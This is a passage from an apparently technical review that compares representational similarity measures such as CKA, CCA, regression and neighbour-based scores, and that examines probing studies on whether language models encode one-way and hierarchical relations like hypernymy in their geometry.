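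The correction guarantees that two representations close to a third are not too far from each other. As with cosines between concepts, this guarantees little at moderate scores. In this example, two of the CKA scores are 0.71 and the third is 0. The correction also fails for mean CCA when layers have different widths, since scores of 1, 1 and 0 become angles of 0°, 0° and 90°. Williams and colleagues first bring the layers to a common width, for example by adding columns of zeros. Their rotation-invariant distance then gives 45°, 45° and 90°, as CKA does. The two kinds of distance do not always agree this well. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) shows that CKA can differ two- or threefold from the similarity score that corresponds to a shape distance.

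The method still gives no direction, by design. Williams and colleagues allow only alignments that can be undone, such as rotations and reorderings of units, so fitting X to Y leaves the same error as fitting Y to X. Containment arises when the map from one layer to the other discards information. An angle of 45° can therefore occur with or without containment. A single unit that correlates at 0.84 with x₁ is also at 45° from Y, although neither contains the other and R² is 0.71 in both directions.

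### Regression and alignment, one way at a time

Neuroscientists often judge a model of the brain by how well its units predict recorded neurons. This rewards a model for containing what the neurons represent and charges it nothing for whatever else it contains. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) therefore runs the regression both ways, from model units to neurons and from neurons to model units, and scores each on held-out data. The two results are then combined as

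2 · R_fwd · R_rev / (R_fwd + R_rev)

which is pulled towards the lower of the two. With the toy values of 1 and 0.5, it gives 0.67.

A one-way regression score is not a reliable measure of whether two networks compute the same function. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) compares different solutions to the same task in networks simple enough to analyse exactly. Some layers keep information that the task does not need, and others keep only what it needs. Among networks computing the same function, R² was lowest when predicting the first kind of layer from the second, and the score mostly reflected the type of solution. This is expected if the score measures how much of one layer's information is contained in the other, but it would mislead anyone who took a low R² to mean that the networks do different things.

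*On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders* (2024) goes furthest in treating one-way comparison as the proper notion, and describes alignment as "fundamentally an asymmetric notion of similarity". An encoder, here, is a function from texts to vectors. The distance from encoder g to encoder h is the smallest worst-case error, over all texts, that an affine map of g (an invertible matrix plus a shift) makes in reproducing h:

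d(h, g) = inf over ψ of sup over texts s of |h(s) − ψ(g(s))|

Invertible maps can produce an asymmetry because they can shrink a direction arbitrarily close to zero. Shrinking x₂ brings X arbitrarily close to [x₁, 0], but no map can recover x₂ from a column of zeros.

The paper proves that "distance zero" is a preorder. It also proves that if g can be mapped onto h with distance zero, the rank of h (the number of independent directions it uses) is at most the rank of g. If the ranks are also equal, the two encoders are exact affine copies of each other. The paper cites the mathematician William Lawvere's remark that symmetry is artificial and that many theorems about distance don't need it, and it constructs one-way distances that satisfy the triangle inequality.

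The experiments used ELECTRA, RoBERTa and 25 copies of BERT trained from different random starts. Fitting each encoder to every other showed that some were consistently easier to map to, almost regardless of the starting encoder. This seems to be partly due to rank. On three of the text-classification datasets, an encoder's approximate rank correlated with how hard it was to map to (0.31, 0.61 and 0.39), but not with how well it mapped to others. Some encoders may therefore be easy to map to because they are simple. A layer that gave every text the same vector would be the easiest of all to map to, but that would not make it similar to every other layer.

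*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* defines similarity through conditional information. Two representations are similar if, once you have either one, the other adds no usable information about the input. When one representation contains the other but not vice versa, this holds in only one direction. If the allowed predictors are linear and the errors are assumed to be Gaussian, the score in each direction is exactly R². The symmetric score is the smaller of the two, so X and Y get 0.5, where mean CCA gave them 1.

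The same paper tested one-way behaviour by "stitching", which joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained map and measures how much accuracy remains. Across 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, the results were often similar in both directions, but for many pairs they differed widely. Differences in depth are one simple reason, because a layer's output can be computed from its input, but the input usually can't be computed from the output.

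### Nearest neighbours

Regression looks for weighted sums, so it misses relations that are not linear. If y = x², then x determines y, but y leaves the sign of x open. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, use a score that can register this, the Information Imbalance, which *Ranking the information content of distance measures* (2021) had proposed for comparing distance measures. For each of N inputs, find its nearest neighbour in X, and then look up how near that neighbour is in Y, where rank 1 is the nearest:

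Δ(X → Y) = 2/(N − 1) × (average rank in Y of the nearest neighbour in X)

The result is close to 0 if neighbours in X are also neighbours in Y, and about 1 if X reveals nothing about Y.

In a synthetic test, Acevedo and colleagues made Y by applying a linear map to X and adding noise. The Information Imbalance was correctly lower from X to Y than from Y to X, while CKA and two other symmetric scores measured only how much the representations differed. On real sentences, the very large DeepSeek-V3 predicted the neighbourhoods of the much smaller Llama3-8b better than the reverse. English sentences also tended to predict their translations better than the translations predicted them.

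Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, draw a much bigger conclusion from a different neighbour score. Their cycle-kNN score from X to Y takes an input, finds its k nearest neighbours in Y, finds the k nearest neighbours of each of *those* in X, and counts a success if the original input is among them. They applied it to 22 vision models, 29 language models and 7 models of three-dimensional point clouds, with k = 10:

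| First → second | Score | Score in reverse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision → language | 0.577 | 0.566 | 0.010 |
| Point clouds → language | 0.628 | 0.598 | 0.030 |
| Point clouds → vision | 0.720 | 0.674 | 0.046 |

The vision–language gap was positive for 530 of the 638 pairs of models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that representations of every kind converge towards the structure of language.

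The asymmetry may well be real, but it is weak support for that conclusion. The models had finished training, so the scores don't show one representation moving towards another. The asymmetry also doesn't imply that one representation contains the other. Their own proof that the score can be asymmetric uses six inputs and two layers of one unit each, with scores of 5/6 and 3/6. Two single units always predict each other with the same R², so the gap must come from how the points are spaced. Zhang and colleagues similarly attribute the effect to language models packing their points more tightly, and their simulations produce it by adding more noise to one of two matched spaces.

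Zhang and colleagues prove that the two directions must agree when k = 1, as long as every point has a unique nearest neighbour. But they report a positive, statistically significant gap between the directions at every k they tried, including 1. Unless ties were common, the calculation must contain an error.

As a supplement, they computed a directional version of CKA, and they acknowledge that a difference in the number of dimensions between two layers can itself create an asymmetry. The simplest way to make CKA directional is to divide ‖YᵀX‖² by the square of one layer's norm, ‖XᵀX‖² or ‖YᵀY‖², instead of by the product of the two norms. If Y = [x₁] and X = [x₁, x₁], which stores the same unit twice, ordinary CKA is 1 and R² is 1 in both directions, but the directional score is 2 when dividing by ‖YᵀY‖² and 0.5 when dividing by ‖XᵀX‖².

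In the study, directional CKA agreed with cycle-kNN for vision and language (2.07 from vision to language, 0.63 in reverse). For point clouds and vision, the two disagreed on direction, with directional CKA at 5.6 from point clouds to vision and 17.4 in reverse. So they cannot both measure which representation contains the other, and perhaps neither does.

### The case for symmetric scores

*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey by researchers from psychology, neuroscience and machine learning, recommends symmetric scores when the aim is only to measure how alike two systems are. The order in which the systems are compared shouldn't affect the result. The survey also describes many directional scores, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence (how far one probability distribution departs from another), as hard to interpret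 as measures of similarity. Such scores are better suited to training one system to resemble another, because one system stays fixed and so sets the direction.

Muttenthaler and colleagues don't insist on symmetry, though, and they accept that symmetric scores hide which of two systems holds more information or is noisier. But they worry that asymmetric scores fail in other ways. In their example, one system uses 99% of its neurons for signal A and 1% for signal B, and another does the reverse. Regression scores the two as identical, though most of their activity serves different purposes. RSA, which compares tables of distances, scores them as very different, though they hold the same information.

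The photographs are a small example of this. For [x₁, 10·x₂] and [10·x₁, x₂], R² is 1 in both directions and CKA is 0.02. But mean CCA, which is symmetric, also gives 1, so the example shows the effect of scale more than the effect of symmetry.

That weakens the argument for preferring a score because it is symmetric. Taking the smaller of the two one-way scores gives a symmetric score, whereas CKA doesn't preserve the direction. Computing both one-way scores requires a second regression. CKA is still worth reporting alongside the two R² values, because neither of them shows which signal dominates a layer.

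## Do language models encode one-way and chained relations in their geometry?

A vector space can represent any finite hierarchy, but a language model's vectors may not. Researchers have tested whether they do since BERT, mostly using WordNet as the reference. Their results range from barely above chance to apparent success.

### Early probes on BERT

In 2020 Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained a probe with one hidden layer on pairs of BERT vectors, joined end to end, to predict whether one word was a hypernym of the other. According to Cao and colleagues, its accuracy was above 0.90 when its training data had included the more specific word but not the general one. When the data had included neither, accuracy fell below 0.60, close to chance. The probe had apparently learned about particular words rather than the relation. The test was small (576 pairs) and covered only words with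 a single sense, which leaves out most everyday nouns.

Tomasz Limisiewicz and David Mareček (2021) got a more encouraging result. They trained linear probes to predict a word's depth and the number of steps between two words in WordNet, much as Hewitt and Manning had done for parse trees. About twenty of BERT's dimensions were enough. But the two words always came from the same sentence, so the probes may have used clues from the sentence.

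Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng (2022) directly tested chained relations with a probe that classified a pair of words by finding the most similar pair in its training data. When the probe correctly accepted both links of a chain, such as robin–bird and bird–animal, it also accepted the outer pair, robin–animal, about 80% of the time.

This may not be transitivity, because the training data included indirect pairs like robin–animal alongside the direct ones, so the probe could have learned to accept distant pairs without following any chain. The 80% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the probe accepts true pairs in general. If it accepts 80% of all true pairs, then accepting both links doesn't make it more likely to accept the outer pair.

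### Six relations and unseen words

Cao and colleagues designed their experiment to remove these shortcuts. They took nouns from SemCor, a collection of articles in which annotators had marked each word's WordNet sense, and gathered pairs that had one of six relations: hypernymy and its reverse, hyponymy; holonymy (whole to part) and its reverse, meronymy; synonymy; and antonymy. They added 500,000 unrelated pairs as a seventh class. The probe is bilinear, with one matrix W for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score.

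They took several precautions:

- The test words never appear in training in any form. If "body" and "leg" are in the training data, "bodies" and "legs" are not in the test.
- The two words of a pair never come from the same sentence.
- The probe trains only on direct hypernyms and hyponyms, so it never sees a pair like robin–animal.
- The probe sees each pair in only one order. If it trains on robin–bird, it does not train on bird–robin.
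- A second probe trains on random vectors with the same labels. Its score shows what a probe can get from the label frequencies alone, and Cao and colleagues subtract it from the real probe's score.

They tested three language models: ModernBERT, which fills in masked words; LLaMA-3.1-8B, which predicts the next token; and LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model that, like ModernBERT, uses the context on both sides of a word. A fourth set of vectors came from fastText, which ignores context.

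"Predictability" below is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's predictions of a relation that are right) and recall (the share of true cases of the relation that it finds). "Directionality" is the share of pairs for which the probe gives both the right relation in the original order and the correct reverse relation after a swap. All figures are after subtracting the control.

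| Relation | Predictability, LLaMA | Predictability, fastText | Directionality, LLaMA | Directionality, fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Hyponymy | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Holonymy | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Meronymy | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Synonymy | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| Antonymy | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Unrelated | 0.46 | 0.36 | – | – |

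On real relations, no model scored above 0.27 for predictability or above 0.18 for directionality. LLaMA did best of the four models on all the asymmetric relations. The probe was much better at recognising that two words are unrelated than at naming the relation between two related words.

The directionality scores are low partly because the probe must classify each pair correctly in both orders. Before subtracting the control, LLaMA's F1 was 0.49 for hypernymy and 0.46 for hyponymy. If the probe got those shares of pairs right in the two orders, and its answers were independent, it would get both right about 23% of the time. The actual figure was 25%. This comparison is rough because F1 is not exactly a share of right answers, but it suggests that the probe's answer to "robin, bird" has little to do with its answer to "bird, robin".

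Scores were lower on symmetric relations than on asymmetric ones, the opposite of what Miyashita's objection would suggest. If these vectors encoded little except similarity, synonymy should be the easiest relation to read from them. But no model scored above 0.12 on synonymy, although Cao and colleagues had made the test harder by removing pairs with the same dictionary form, such as "bird" and "birds".

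The test of chained relations applied a probe trained only on direct hypernyms to hypernyms two to nine steps apart. LLaMA's controlled score stayed above 0.10 up to six steps, then declined, and was below zero at nine. Its average was 0.15 for hypernymy and 0.12 for hyponymy. ModernBERT averaged 0.11 and 0.06, and LLaDA and fastText were below zero.

The scores before subtraction are higher, at 0.55 and 0.54 for LLaMA, but this test contains only hypernyms and hyponyms, in equal numbers, so guessing at random between those two answers would score about 0.50. The probe had to choose among seven answers, which is harder, but its scores are still weak evidence that it follows chains.

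Cao and colleagues suggest that context helps with short chains but not long ones, because sentences about gyms and sentences about buildings both mention being "in" them, while sentences about "objects" are too general to share much with either. When they switched off or scrambled the attention mechanism, which carries information between words, LLaMA's score on indirect hypernyms rose by 0.07 on average. Hiding the word itself lowered the score by 0.24. The information about these longer chains in LLaMA's vectors therefore comes mostly from the word, and the surrounding sentence seems to add noise.

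The study's bilinear probe cannot find relations that the vectors encode in a more complicated way. The main results use only each model's final layer, the three language models differ in size and training data, and SemCor's English predates the 1970s. So the low scores show that one general matrix per relation recovers little about unseen nouns in running text, but other methods might recover more.

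### Concepts as sets of attributes

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, reaches a much more positive conclusion with a different method. Xiong looks for the attributes of each word, rather than directly for the relation between two words, and uses those attributes to infer that one concept falls under another.

The idea comes from formal concept analysis, which starts from a yes/no table of objects and attributes, like the toy table of animals. A formal concept pairs a set of objects with a set of attributes, where the objects are exactly those that have all the attributes, and the attributes are exactly those that all the objects share. In the toy table, the objects bird and robin and the attributes "animal" and "feathers" form one such concept. Ordering the concepts by their sets of objects gives a lattice, a partial order in which any two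 concepts have a most specific concept above both and a most general one below both.

Xiong proposes that each attribute has a direction d and a threshold τ in the model's space, much like a unit of a sparse autoencoder, and that an object with vector v has the attribute if v·d ≥ τ. A concept with several attributes is the region where all those conditions hold.

Xiong proves that this always gives a lattice, which Xiong's appendix describes as a standard result once the yes/no table is fixed. Any such table gives a lattice, even one made from directions picked at random, so the evidence has to come from how well the lattice matches a hierarchy that people recognise.

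Xiong tested this on five parts of WordNet, each with 1,009 to 7,704 objects. WordNet doesn't list attributes, so Xiong used GPT-4o to write them ("can fly", "lays eggs") and fill in a table of which objects have which attributes. Xiong then fitted a direction for each attribute from the tested model's vectors for objects with and without it. The directions recovered the table with an F1 of up to 83.2%, compared with about 45% for random directions.

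To compare two concepts A and B, Xiong projects each onto all the attribute directions, which gives a profile π with one number per attribute, and scales each profile to length 1. The score for "A is a kind of B" is

Σ φ(π_B(m)) · σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m))

Both sums run over the attributes m. The function σ squeezes A's number to between 0 and 1, and φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ) gives more weight to attributes that are strong in B. So the score is high if A has those attributes, and swapping A and B changes it.

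When the four columns of the toy vectors are used as the attributes, the four correct pairs score between 0.600 and 0.613, and every other ordered pair of distinct concepts scores at most 0.597. A threshold in that narrow gap recovers the hierarchy. However, animal scores only 0.589 against itself, so the same threshold would wrongly reject the claim that an animal is an animal. The guarantees of a lattice apply to the yes/no table but not to this score.

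With LLaMA-3.1-8B, the score recovered WordNet's order with these F1 percentages:

| Part of WordNet | Random directions | Directions from simple averages | Fitted directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 47.3 | 66.7 | 77.1 |
| Plants | 47.6 | 63.8 | 70.4 |
| Food | 33.3 | 55.7 | 75.4 |
| Events | 50.2 | 59.1 | 68.3 |
| Cognition | 49.8 | 56.8 | 69.6 |

The fitted directions beat both baselines everywhere, so the vectors contain information about attributes that lines up with WordNet. But GPT-4o supplied a lot of the structure. Its labels determine which attributes exist and which objects have them, and it probably learned about the same taxonomies from its own training text. It would help to test how well GPT-4o's table recovers WordNet's order without LLaMA's vectors.

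The F1 scores also mix two abilities, telling related concepts from unrelated ones and getting the direction of the relation right. If the false pairs are mostly random, a method can score well with only the first ability, as cosine similarity did when Vendrov and colleagues tested it on WordNet.

Xiong's examples of combining concepts suggest that similarity still plays a large part. The "meet" of two concepts should contain only things that are both, but the top results for horse and zebra are horse, pony, stallion, mare and foal, none of which is a zebra. The formulas are also puzzling. By definition, the meet needs every attribute of both concepts, yet the formula for its profile takes the smaller of the two values for each attribute. For bird and fish in the toy table, this gives animal, the concept above them.

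### Hierarchy as right angles

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the vectors a model uses to choose its output. The model scores each token by the inner product of the final layer's output vector with the token's own vector, called its unembedding.

They start from what a vector ℓ for "animal" should do. Adding it to the final layer's output should make animal words more likely, but it shouldn't change the odds of "dog" against "eagle", because both are animals. The change in the log-odds of two tokens is the inner product of ℓ with the difference between their vectors. So the odds stay the same only if "dog" and "eagle" have the same inner product with ℓ. From this, Park and colleagues prove that the vector for a narrower concept is the vector for the broader one plus a part at right angles to it:

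ℓ_animal · (ℓ_bird − ℓ_animal) = 0

The toy vectors have this property, since animal·(bird − animal) = 1 − 1 = 0 and bird·(robin − bird) = 2 − 2 = 0. Swapping bird and animal gives bird·(animal − bird) = 1 − 2 = −1. The condition is the case of equality in the earlier length test, x·y ≥ ‖y‖², so it can express direction even though the inner product is symmetric.

Park and colleagues predicted that a parent category's vector would be perpendicular to the difference between the child's vector and the parent's. They tested this on 593 WordNet noun categories in Gemma-2B, a language model with 2,048 dimensions, after whitening the unembeddings (rescaling the space so that the token vectors vary equally in all directions). The cosine between the parent's vector and the difference was close to 0, but it was far from 0 when they replaced the parent with a random category.

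The blog post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same pattern appears where it shouldn't. Its experiments used the same code with other categories. Words for joy were at right angles to the vector for sadness, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The pattern also appeared with five nonsense categories, each made of about a hundred random objects, and with real animal categories when the unembedding matrix was random and untrained. The abstract of the conference version calls the results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

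The argument starts from a model whose whitened token vectors are all at right angles. Take six tokens, a to f, and call a, b and c "bleggs" and a alone a "lant". The post defines the blegg vector as a + b + c, which makes blegg·(lant − blegg) equal to 1 − 3 = −2, not 0. The average, (a + b + c)/3, has the length that Park and colleagues' definition requires and makes the product 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. With this correction, the objection holds.

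The same calculation works for any categories. If the token vectors are at right angles and have length 1, and each concept's vector is the average of its tokens, then

ℓ_w · ℓ_z = (number of tokens in both w and z) / (|w| · |z|)

where |w| is the number of tokens in w. If every token in z is also in w, this equals 1/|w|, which is the squared length of ℓ_w, so the right angle follows automatically. It comes from one word list containing another, and the researchers took the word lists from WordNet. The model's training plays no part.

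When Park and colleagues assigned the vectors to words at random, the right angles remained. They then estimated each category's vector from its own random 70% of the tokens, so that a child category's sample was no longer contained in its parent's. If the token vectors are at right angles to each other, this should lower the cosine to about −0.24 when the child has half as many tokens as the parent, and to about −0.19 when it has a third. The cosine did fall to around −0.2 for the shuffled vectors, but it stayed close to 0 for the real ones.

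A vector estimated from some of the animal words also fits animal words that were not used to estimate it. This result survives the objection because it would not happen if animal words had no shared component. The other findings, including the right angles for full word lists, could also hold for meaningless categories. The example of joy and sadness is less damaging than it seems, because under Park and colleagues' definition a word without a feature should have an inner product of 0 with that feature's vector. But this means a right angle can't distinguish an opposite from something unrelated.

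*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) explains hierarchical geometry by how often words appear near one another, without requiring exact right angles. In word2vec vectors, the directions of greatest variance separate branches of WordNet in order, from broad divisions to fine ones, and the same pattern appears in large language models. The paper calls hierarchical geometry "real and robust".

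Nearness is symmetric, but it can still produce nested groups like those of hierarchical clustering. These groups form a hierarchy of sorts, but they do not put "bird" above "robin".

### A separate map for each level

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, moved from studying output vectors and single tokens to studying the model's internal layers and longer names. They used five domains (locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics) with chains such as Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia.

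The method takes a prompt like "Osaka is part of" and fits a linear map that approximates how the model gets from its vector for "Osaka" at one layer to its vector for "Japan" at a later layer. It fits a separate map for each domain and each level of the hierarchy. Running the map backwards from "Japan" gives a direction that should be typical of places in Japan. To classify a new place, the method chooses the parent whose direction has the largest inner product with the place's vector.

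The test uses branches of the tree that played no part in fitting the maps. For locations, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. They kept only cases where the model itself had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. They also checked whether the directions affect the output, by subtracting the direction for one parent and adding the direction for another, such as France and Germany in a sentence about Paris. The intervention succeeds if the new parent becomes more likely than the old one. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with a support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) as the comparison:

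| Domain | Correct parent, standard classifier | Correct parent, fitted maps | Successful interventions, fitted maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Research topics | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| People | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Organisations | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Organisms | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The maps worked best with about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose layers have roughly 3,000 to 5,000. A map fitted on one domain often picked the right parents in another, but interventions with it failed much more often. Mattia Proietti and Alessandro Lenci had found something similar in 2025 for part–whole relations, which shared a direction only within categories such as vehicles or mammals.

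Sakata and colleagues show that models encode which parent an item belongs to. Their test doesn't address direction, because it never checks the reverse relation, such as whether Japan is part of Osaka. It also doesn't require the links to be consistent with each other. For the Chinese city of Leping, the method chose India as the country, Eastern Asia as the region and Asia as the continent. The region and continent are correct, but India isn't in Eastern Asia, so the three answers don't form a chain.

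They also argue that hierarchies have a similar overall shape in every domain. CKA could not test this because it needs the same inputs in both representations, and an item in one domain, such as Osaka, has no counterpart in a tree of organisms. They instead used a method from topology that compares the shapes of two clouds of points without pairing them up. The average distance was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and ordinary nouns from text. However, the hierarchical points had passed through the fitted maps, while the nouns came straight from the model, which may account for some of the gap.

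### Matching patterns without matching directions

Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, looked for relations between concepts that are far apart, such as "boiling water" and 100 °C. They used Shepard and Chipman's idea of a second-order isomorphism rather than fitting a probe. In a second-order isomorphism, the pattern of relations within one set matches the pattern within the other. Shepard and Chipman argued that the mind's representation of a square need not be square, but should be closer to its representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash.

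Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in 2008, tests for such a match by correlating two tables of distances.

Cowley and colleagues apply RSA to two sets of concepts inside one model:

1. For each concept, average the activations on text that expresses it and subtract the average on text that doesn't. The water texts never mention numerical temperatures, and the temperature texts never mention water.
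2. Within each set, compute the *moves*, meaning the differences between pairs of concept vectors, from colder to warmer. "Icy water" to "boiling water" is one move, and its partner is the move from 1 °C to 100 °C.
3. In each set, compute the cosine distance between every two moves.
4. Correlate the rankings of these distances across the two sets.

The analysis uses rankings because earlier research found that cosine distances between distant concepts don't grow in proportion to differences in meaning, although their order is still informative. CKA would use the magnitudes.

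With 18 water words in the language model Gemma-2-2b, the correlation was 0.62. Randomly reassigning the words to temperatures gave 0.31 on average, and only 5% of reassignments reached 0.41. The average is above 0 because moves that share a concept resemble each other whatever the words mean. For example, if all the concept vectors had the same length and were at right angles to each other, two moves starting from "icy water" would have a cosine of 0.5.

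The water descriptions and Celsius temperatures were arranged similarly, but a move between two descriptions and the matching move in Celsius had an average cosine of only 0.07, so they were nearly at right angles. A linear probe therefore had no shared "warmer" direction to find. Sparse autoencoder features didn't connect the two scales either, since "boiling water" and 100 °C shared none of their twenty strongest features.

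Someone who looked only for a common direction would wrongly conclude that the model treats the temperatures of water and the numbers on a thermometer as unrelated. Comparing similarities reveals the link, and this method has no fitted parameters that could create the pattern themselves. The 32-billion-parameter models OLMo-3.1 and Qwen3 gave similar results.

The analysis also found matching arrangements for three metaphors, in which people talk about arguments as war, ideas as food and importance as size. The texts used each word only literally, so "attack" meant an armed assault. The match for ideas and food was fragile, and at one layer, removing a single weak concept vector made it no longer significant. The analysis also compared pairs of professions, such as doctor–patient–clinic and lawyer–client–law firm, but only 2 of 10 pairs beat chance. Cowley and colleagues suggest that the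 professions were already too close together, so other similarities obscured the roles.

Like CKA, RSA on moves still cannot distinguish a pattern from its mirror image, so reversing the sign of every temperature vector would not change the score of 0.62. The test therefore shows that the two scales have the same internal pattern, but not which end is hot. Temperature also isn't a hierarchy. The result supports the claim that similarities can reveal relations, but not that they can reveal one-way relations.

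### Why the answers differ

These studies give different answers partly because they test different things, and partly because they supply different amounts of help.

| Study | What people or other models supplied | Test of direction | Test of chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Relation labels for other words | Swapped pairs | Pairs 2 to 9 steps apart |
| Xiong | Attributes and labels from GPT-4o | Only as part of one overall score | Only as part of one overall score |
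| Park and colleagues | WordNet's list of words for each concept | Built into the right-angle condition | Right angles between successive steps |
| Sakata and colleagues | Domain, level and possible parents | None | Each link separately |
| Cowley and colleagues | Pairing of concepts across two sets | None | None |

The study with the lowest scores is the only one that swaps pairs and tests long chains on unseen words. It also uses the noisiest vectors, each taken from one word in one sentence. Xiong averages the vectors of synonyms without any surrounding text, Park and colleagues use one fixed vector per token, and Cowley and colleagues build each vector from 72 prompts. Removing the context improved LLaMA's scores on chains, so part of the difference between the studies' results probably comes from the sentences and not from what the models have learned about the words.

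Using one matrix for all nouns is another limitation. Sakata and colleagues found that the directions that affect a model's output differ from domain to domain. If a model stores "is a kind of" in one set of dimensions for birds and in another for buildings, a single matrix has to cover both, and fitting it to birds may not improve its results on buildings. That would also explain why Ravichander and colleagues' probe did well on familiar words and poorly on new ones.

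Models may also fail to encode chained relations in their geometry because they don't need to store them. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways to work out that A outranks C from the facts that A outranks B and B outranks C. One is to learn an ordered arrangement of the items in advance and read off the answer, as when people know at once that a windmill is larger than a toaster, though most have never compared them. The other is to reason through the facts one by one, as with "Leo is taller than Max, and Max is taller than Owen".

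If a model compares items using a stored arrangement, its accuracy should rise with the distance between them, because distant items are easier to tell apart. If it works out the order by reasoning, accuracy should fall with distance, because distant items take more steps. Of 18 language models, 15 showed both patterns. Their accuracy rose with distance on familiar orderings, such as countries by population, and fell with distance on people's heights given in the prompt. When models reasoned step by step, 18 of 19 needed more reasoning to compare people further apart in the height ordering. Forty human participants showed the same reversal in accuracy after learning one ordering of seven items.

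By this standard, the falling scores in Cao and colleagues' test don't look like the result of a stored ordering. But Russin and colleagues studied orderings such as size, in which any two items can be ranked. In a hierarchy, words further apart on a chain have less in common in meaning, so "gym" and "object" share less than "gym" and "building". Distance may therefore make the order clearer but the connection harder to see. A probe has to detect both the order and the connection to decide whether two words are related and in which direction.

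A fairer test would apply Cao and colleagues' precautions to the averaged vectors that other researchers use, with a separate matrix for each domain and random vectors as the control. High scores on swapped pairs and long chains would then be strong evidence for the geometric view. If scores stayed low, the sentences would no longer plausibly explain them, though a probe that isn't bilinear might still find more.

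## Does the measured geometry track what the network does?

A probe could show that a layer places robin under bird even if no later layer depends on it, and CKA could give two networks a high score even if they behave differently. To test how closely geometry tracks behaviour, some researchers compare similarity scores with behaviour across many networks, while others edit a network's activations and observe how its output changes.

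### Random seeds and deleted components

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt judge a similarity index by whether it responds to differences that change behaviour (sensitivity) and ignores differences that don't (specificity).

To test specificity, Ding and colleagues took five pairs of BERT models that differed only in their training seed. Such models make similar predictions on ordinary inputs, so one would expect their corresponding layers to be similar. But PWCCA, the projection-weighted version of CCA, rated layer 7 of one model as further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own model. CKA did better, rating layer 7 of one model as closer to layer 7 of the other than to layer 4 or layer 10 of its own model. They did not test SVCCA.

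To test sensitivity, they deleted a layer's principal components (the uncorrelated directions that the SVD finds), starting with those of least variance. They then trained a linear probe on what remained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted the damage as detectable once an index put the damaged layer further from the original than a model with a different seed. For BERT's last layer, where the probe started at 80% and guessing gives 50%, the results were:

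| Index | Share of components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The orthogonal Procrustes distance measures the gap left after rotating one representation to fit the other as closely as possible. Ding and colleagues report that CKA fails to detect changes outside the top ten components.

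The formula for linear CKA explains this. If the components have variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … and only the first k remain, the CKA between the damaged layer and the original is

√[(λ₁² + … + λₖ²) / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)]

CKA squares the variances, so small ones have almost no effect on the score. In the photograph example, the layer X′ = [x₁, 10·x₂] responds ten times as strongly to light as to the animal. Deleting the animal pattern produces a layer whose CKA with the original is 0.99995, although no probe could then separate birds from fish.

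Both tests rely on assumptions about which differences matter, and the first assumption is partly wrong. Seeds sometimes do change behaviour. So Ding and colleagues also built benchmarks that measure behaviour directly. Each benchmark takes a set of representations, picks the one with the best accuracy as the reference, and asks whether representations further from the reference also differ more from it in accuracy. These are some of the rank correlations for language models:

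| What varies | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Film reviews (probe) | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components | Film reviews (probe) | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Seed of fine-tuning | Misleading word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Seeds of pretraining and fine-tuning | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Seeds of pretraining and fine-tuning | Numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

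The high figures in the first row are weaker evidence than they seem, because any index that varies with depth would score well. Deep layers differ from shallow ones in both geometry and probe accuracy.

The third row is the most relevant to one-way relations. The models had learned to judge whether one sentence implies another, and the test used pairs that share their words without the first implying the second, such as "the judge called the actor" and "the actor called the judge". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60% among 100 copies of BERT that did about equally well on ordinary pairs. All three indices detected part of this difference, even though Ding and colleagues computed them only on ordinary pairs. PWCCA detected the most, so some of its sensitivity to seeds reflects real differences in behaviour. In the last two rows, the indices predict almost nothing.

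### Moving CKA without changing the answers

CKA can also change a great deal when behaviour does not. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove this for a simple edit. Take a centred representation X, leave a subset S of the inputs where it is, and shift all the others by the same distance c in the same direction. As c grows, the linear CKA between the original and the edited version tends to

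ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) · √D

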